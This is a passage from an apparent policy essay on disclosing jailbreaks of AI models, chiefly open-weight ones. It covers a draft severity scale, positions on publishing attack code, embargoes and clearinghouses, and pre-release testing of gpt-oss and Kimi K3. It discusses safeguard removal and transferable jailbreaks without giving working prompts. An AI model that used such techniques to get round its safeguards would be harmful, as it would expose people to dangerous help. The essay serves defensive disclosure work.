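Part of the trouble was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's proposed rating system, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, is meant to provide one. It remains an early draft and covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic describes the procedure as follows:

1. Score the capability gain over existing tools. If it is zero, stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, or "Informational".
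2. Otherwise, score the breadth of the gain, the ease of turning the jailbreak into an attack and the ease of obtaining the technique.
3. Add up the four scores to get a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is several times more serious than the one below.
4. Raise the level if the scores understate the danger. Nobody can lower it.

The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably have rated at or near the bottom of this scale, since weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, so this doesn't prove that the government was wrong by any standard that existed in June. An agreed scale would at least have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about.

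Many jailbreaks of open-weight models are also easy to rate at the first step. If people can already download a copy of a model with its safeguards removed, another way to remove them adds no capability and rates CJS-0. The first method that works on a powerful tamper-resistant model would score high on capability gain and go on to the remaining steps.

The researcher's decision whether to publish a method like that affects its rating. Its discoverability score is zero while a trusted person keeps it confidential and rises to the maximum once it is public.

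The last step partly accounts for unfixable flaws by letting raters raise a rating when a jailbreak exploits something so fundamental that no mitigation will be available soon. Nearly every method of removing safeguards from released weights meets that description, so applying the adjustment automatically would raise almost all their ratings and do little to show which methods matter. It makes more sense to reserve the adjustment for methods that give attackers a substantial new capability.

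A higher rating is also less useful to an open-weight developer. Anthropic plans to start deploying protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class. A company that has released its weights could do little more than stop distributing the model and warn deployers. The rating would mainly help the company decide how to build its next model and the researcher decide how much to publish.

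Ratings can also go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before then, but it would now rate CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw. The rating of a method for removing safeguards can also rise if the method still works on more capable models. A developer planning to release new weights would therefore need to rate old methods again on the new model, including those that once rated CJS-0.

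## Proposals for disclosure when no patch is possible

Existing rules leave most of the disclosure decision to the researcher when nobody can patch a model. There are four main positions on what the researcher should do: publish everything, publish the findings but withhold the artefacts, give the artefacts only to vetted researchers, or withhold any technique that unlocks a sufficiently dangerous capability. Others want new institutions to pass reports on, or want outsiders to look for flaws before developers release the weights.

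### Publish everything

Supporters of full publication argue that attackers already have substitutes, while defenders need code they can run. *PAST2HARM* (2026), which presents a jailbreak of deployed models, covers only three models and 100 prompts and proposes no defence. It justifies these limits by arguing that a quick report with reproducible code helps the safety community more than a fuller evaluation six months later, and that an untested defence could make the problem look solved.

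The argument for publishing quickly is stronger for released weights than for hosted models, because waiting six months won't produce a patch. But the argument supports only publishing the finding soon, and an early warning doesn't have to include code.

The best objection is that publishing code lets people use an attack they could never have built, as the automated abliteration tool apparently did. Supporters can reply that those people could already download a model someone else had stripped. That reply works for an ordinary open-weight model, but it fails if nobody has stripped the model yet or if the code also works on closed models. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) notes that attacks developed with access to a model's weights sometimes work on unrelated models, so opening one model may make others less safe. Anyone with the code could develop attacks on the open model and then try them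 on a hosted one.

### Publish the findings and withhold the artefacts

Maple and colleagues reject complete openness as the default for jailbreak research. They would publish overall results, broad attack categories, scoring methods and sanitised examples. Before releasing more, they would ask whether the extra detail merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs. They would also consider how severe the weakness is, whether it transfers to other models and whether anyone can patch it, treating the lack of a patch as a reason to release less.

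Wallace and colleagues took a similar approach with gpt-oss, keeping the retrained weights private. They acknowledged that even a general description of the training could help attackers, but thought the benefits of transparency outweighed this risk.

Critics object that nobody can check a result without the materials. Researchers can address this by releasing the code for a defence, which outsiders need to test, while withholding any tool that attacks it. This is a better answer than the usual one, that conference reviewers can examine private code, because reviewers have limited time. They might have missed a detail like the fixed order of examples in the tests of RepNoise, a defence whose code could be released.

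As with BadUSB, withholding the code may also achieve little unless researchers leave out part of the description too.

### Give the artefacts to vetted researchers

Tiered access is meant to keep the work checkable without making it public. Schwarz shares his restricted transcripts with affected companies partly for regression testing, which checks whether a later version of a model has reintroduced an old flaw. An open-weight developer could use them to test its next model against the same attack.

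The main objection is that someone may leak the material. If 50 people hold it and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 percent in the first year and 92 percent over five years. With five recipients, the five-year figure falls to about 22 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they are a reason to keep the list of recipients short.

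A short list of approved recipients excludes good researchers, especially those without a well-known employer. Owiredu-Ashley offers summaries of two withheld test objectives to "verified AI safety researchers" and has to decide himself who qualifies. An institution could make these decisions more consistently, as IBBIS does for the data on AI-designed proteins. Even if the material leaked after three years, defenders would have had that time while few attackers had access to it, although the delay helps much less if the technique is easy to rediscover.

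### Withhold above a threshold of dangerous capability

Thresholds are so far better developed for releasing models than for publishing jailbreaks. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model's weights only when they have credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks, and to restrict access more for more dangerous models. Under a similar rule for jailbreaks, researchers could publish most techniques but would withhold any that unlock capabilities above an agreed level.

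OpenAI's safety framework contains one possible threshold for withholding a jailbreak technique. Under the framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. If an open-weight model would reach that level without its safeguards, researchers would withhold any new technique that defeats those safeguards. They could publish techniques for less capable models under ordinary disclosure rules.

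However, outsiders may not be able to check where the threshold lies. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Researchers can't apply a secret threshold, so an independent body would have to publish one, or at least tell researchers which models exceed it.

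Still, a threshold based on what attackers could do in total, rather than on what one paper adds, would catch a gradual increase in danger that the other positions largely miss. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open models could gradually reach dangerous levels even if each adds little to the one before. The same could happen with jailbreak papers, since each author can truthfully say that their paper adds little to the last one.

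The rule would still need an exception for models that attackers can already strip, since withholding another technique would then protect very little.

### Standard reports, legal protection and a coordination centre

Whichever position researchers take, they need someone to report to. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a system for this. The 34 authors include specialists in software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy. Their system would work roughly as follows:

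1. A researcher follows agreed rules of engagement and describes the flaw in a standard report, so that the recipient can easily reproduce it and judge its urgency.
2. The AI company accepts the report through a programme that covers many kinds of flaw. The company promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
3. A shared coordination system sends the report to the other organisations that the flaw may affect.

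Longpre and colleagues consider this urgent partly because jailbreaks can transfer between companies' models.

Distributing flaw reports to the companies running copies matters most for open-weight models, because those companies may be better able to protect people than the developer. A standard report that specifies the exact model and whether the flaw affects modified versions could help deployers quickly see whether they have a problem. Legal protection matters most when a researcher tests the same jailbreak on a hosted model.

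### A clearinghouse with embargoes

Barton-Cooper and Gleave begin with four changes AI companies could make immediately: narrow their secrecy agreements, publish their criteria for severe jailbreaks, accept reports all year and regularly share jailbreak data with one another. Under the narrower agreements, researchers would keep harmful answers and full prompts private but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or "a responsible disclosure period". They could also tell governments and other affected companies.

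In the medium term, an independent clearinghouse would handle reports in four steps:

1. It accepts reports from users and researchers throughout the year, checks who they are and applies suitable confidentiality terms.
2. It grades each jailbreak against a standard scale, with outside specialists checking whether the model's answers are really dangerous.
3. It tells all affected AI companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. A limited embargo gives the companies time to develop a fix, and the clearinghouse helps them share defences, for example by hosting data for training filters.
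4. After the embargo, it helps the researcher publish, pays a reward from a fund that the companies finance, and releases statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long companies take to fix them.

Under the proposal, a researcher could submit one report instead of finding a contact at every company, and a company could no longer quietly downgrade an embarrassing result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also worry that researchers without a good reporting channel may publish in frustration or sell a jailbreak on the black market.

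The embargo assumes that a fix is coming. For open weights, the clearinghouse would need to notify hosting services as well as AI companies, and set a disclosure date that doesn't depend on a fix. It would also need different statistics. A "time to fix" of 14 days would be misleading if it meant that the developer had protected its own hosted copy while everyone else's remained exposed. The number of main hosting services that had added a working filter would be more useful.

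Companies would also join voluntarily, at least at first. The proposal relies on them to pay for the rewards and respond to reports, but some currently don't accept jailbreak reports. A clearinghouse could still warn the public about a company that refused to take part.

### What an embargo should wait for

One option is to delay publication until a successor model is out. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after K3, a gap only slightly longer than a typical software embargo. But people can still use the old model after the new one is released.

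The successor model may have the same weakness. Five days after the date by which Moonshot planned to release K3.1 Pro's weights, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reported that one short text could defeat the model's refusals on nearly all the harmful requests tested. Moonshot had, however, reduced the model's hacking ability, which may limit the harm even when the refusals fail. An embargo until K3.1 Pro's release would therefore have ended with better protection against some misuse but no reliable fix for jailbreaks.

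Waiting for a successor also gives the developer too much control over publication. The developer could delay publication by postponing the next model, or prevent it by never releasing one. A report that arrives late in the next model's training may have to wait for the model after that.

Another option is to delay publication until hosting services have installed filters. Waiting makes sense for prompt jailbreaks but not for safeguard removal, since the filters don't cover private copies.

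The difficulty is finding the services. Developers often know the largest ones, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* says the company was working with inference partners at launch. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that K3's licence places commercial obligations on some companies that sell access to the model. A developer could use the same kind of licence to require a security contact from every large service. This would still miss smaller deployers and anyone who ignored the licence.

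A fixed date is simpler, and no company can delay it by failing to reply, but the number of days is somewhat arbitrary. Thirty days might be plenty for a service that only needs to add a filter, but not for a hospital that has to replace a model.

The best rule for prompt jailbreaks is probably to combine the last two options and publish once the main services have filters or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. Further delay is worthwhile only while it protects more people than it leaves exposed to attackers who already know the technique. For safeguard removal, a researcher can publish the general finding after brief notice. The code needs a separate decision, because privately held copies of the model will remain vulnerable however long the researcher waits. It is safe to release only when it no longer gives attackers anything useful, for example because better models without safeguards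 are freely available.

### Testing gpt-oss before release

A jailbreak report is far more valuable before a model's release, when the developer can still retrain the model, keep it hosted or cancel the release. In the worked example's terms, *f*, the share of harm that defenders can remove, may be close to 1 before the weights are released and close to zero afterwards.

OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss show how a developer can look for problems at this stage. OpenAI compared the larger model with existing open models and tested whether attackers could retrain it to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. Its researchers used web browsing and specialist data to train the model in biology, and hacking exercises to train it in cybersecurity.

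Wallace and colleagues found that the retrained model generally performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged below High capability. In biology, it answered written questions well but was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Further training barely improved its hacking. In simulated networks, every model they tested scored zero unless it received hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability, and the results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

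Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their tests used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. They also measured what retraining could achieve in 2025, and later techniques might work better.

Outsiders reviewed the method but did not decide whether OpenAI should release the model. METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang saw an early draft and details of the training data, and could question OpenAI's researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. These changes made the tests more demanding. For instance, OpenAI added training on faulty laboratory procedures, the area where the model was weakest.

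METR made 17 of the recommendations. It considers five of its six most urgent ones implemented, and the request for clear High-capability criteria only partially addressed. OpenAI had asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR had to let OpenAI review its public account. It removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

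This was a serious attempt to test the model while its flaws could still be fixed. But three invited reviewers can't replace a period in which anyone can report a flaw, and a developer that chooses the reviewers, the scope and the deadline has a lot of control over what they find.

### Eleven days for Kimi K3

Moonshot gave outsiders a very short time to try Kimi K3 before releasing its weights. It began serving the model on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Within days of the launch, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped accepting new subscriptions (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*), which may have kept out some people who would have tested the model.

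UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 on July 23, four days before its weights were released. K3 scored 32 percent on a test of developing software exploits, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders.

The evaluators could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark. Import AI reported that the UK institute planned to test K3 on the same basis as other open models after the weights came out. By then, the results could no longer affect the release.

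The eleven days between the model's launch and the release of its weights were too short for ordinary coordinated disclosure. A researcher who found a jailbreak on launch day and gave 60 days' notice would have published on September 14, seven weeks after the weights. Even the 14 business days that OpenAI allowed for acting on its reviewers' advice would have been too long. Moonshot may have tested the model extensively before launch, but outsiders had little time to find anything it had missed.

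Testers couldn't test safeguard removal through a hosted service, because it doesn't let users alter the weights. A longer hosted period would help with prompt jailbreaks, but vetted testers would need the weights to see how easily an attacker could remove the model's safeguards.

Moonshot planned the same 11-day gap for K3.1 Pro. It announced the model on October 24 and aimed to publish the weights by November 4, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*.

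A developer could instead host a model for, say, 60 days before releasing its weights, and promise to postpone the release if someone reported a severe flaw. The developer would lose some users and give rivals time to release their own models first. The delay is easiest to justify for a model that is clearly more capable than existing open ones, because a mistake with a weaker model would give attackers little they didn't already have.

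### A worked disclosure decision

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt technique that works on an open-weight model, on the copies that several companies host, and on two closed models from other developers. People have already posted copies of the open model with its safeguards removed, so the technique adds little for anyone who can run those copies. It mostly helps attackers who target the hosted copies and the closed models.

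The researcher could tell people in this order:

1. On the first day, report the technique privately to both closed-model developers and the open model's developer. Each gets a few working examples and a proposed publication date. The researcher shouldn't sign an agreement that prevents warning the others. If the technique produces help with weapons, a government evaluator should hear about it too.
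2. A few days later, contact the main hosting services, through the open model's developer if it will help, and a coordinating body such as CERT/CC. The services need examples to train filters. The short gap lets the developers confirm the problem before more people know about it, but the researcher shouldn't wait for every reply, since some companies may not answer, as Rivasseau found.
3. Once both closed models have filters, or after 30 days, warn the public that this class of prompt works on the open model. This reaches deployers the researcher couldn't identify. The warning shouldn't name a closed model that still lacks protection.
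4. Publish the paper when the main hosting services have filters, or after 60 days if some of them still don't.

Suppose, using invented figures, that widespread use of the technique would cause 100 units of harm a month: 60 through the closed models, 30 through hosted copies and 10 through private copies. Filters stop 90 percent of attempts wherever they are installed, which covers all use of the closed models and two-thirds of the use of hosted copies. The remaining harm is then 6 + 12 + 10 = 28 units a month. An embargo that allows time to install the filters can therefore prevent a lot of harm, even though it does nothing about private copies.

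At the end of the embargo, the four positions lead to different papers:

| Level | Publish everything | Withhold artefacts | Vetted access | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| Class | Public | Public | Public | Public, since deployers need it to choose a defence |
| Success rates | Public | Public | Public | Public below the threshold; above it, only for developers and government evaluators |
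| Full description | Public | An outline that leaves out key details | Complete version for vetted researchers | Public below the threshold; private above it |
| Code and prompts | Public | Private, except for examples sent to those building filters | Vetted researchers and those building filters | Public below the threshold if the added risk is small; private above it |

A prompt technique produces no altered weights to release. Some supporters of full publication would skip the embargo, but Zou and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing their code.

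In this case, the researcher should probably publish the class of jailbreak and the success rates, and give the code only to vetted researchers and people building filters. The closed models still have the underlying weakness behind their filters, and an attacker with the code could use the open model to develop variations that get through. Even a filter that stops 90 percent of attempts lets some through, so easier access to the technique would lead to more misuse.

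The answer would change if the technique worked only on the open model. With copies lacking safeguards already available, releasing the code would add little risk and might help deployers test their filters. But if nobody had yet defeated the open model's safeguards and the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the researcher should keep both the code and the full description private. Deployers would still need a warning to stop relying on the safeguards, and the developer would need the details before releasing another model.
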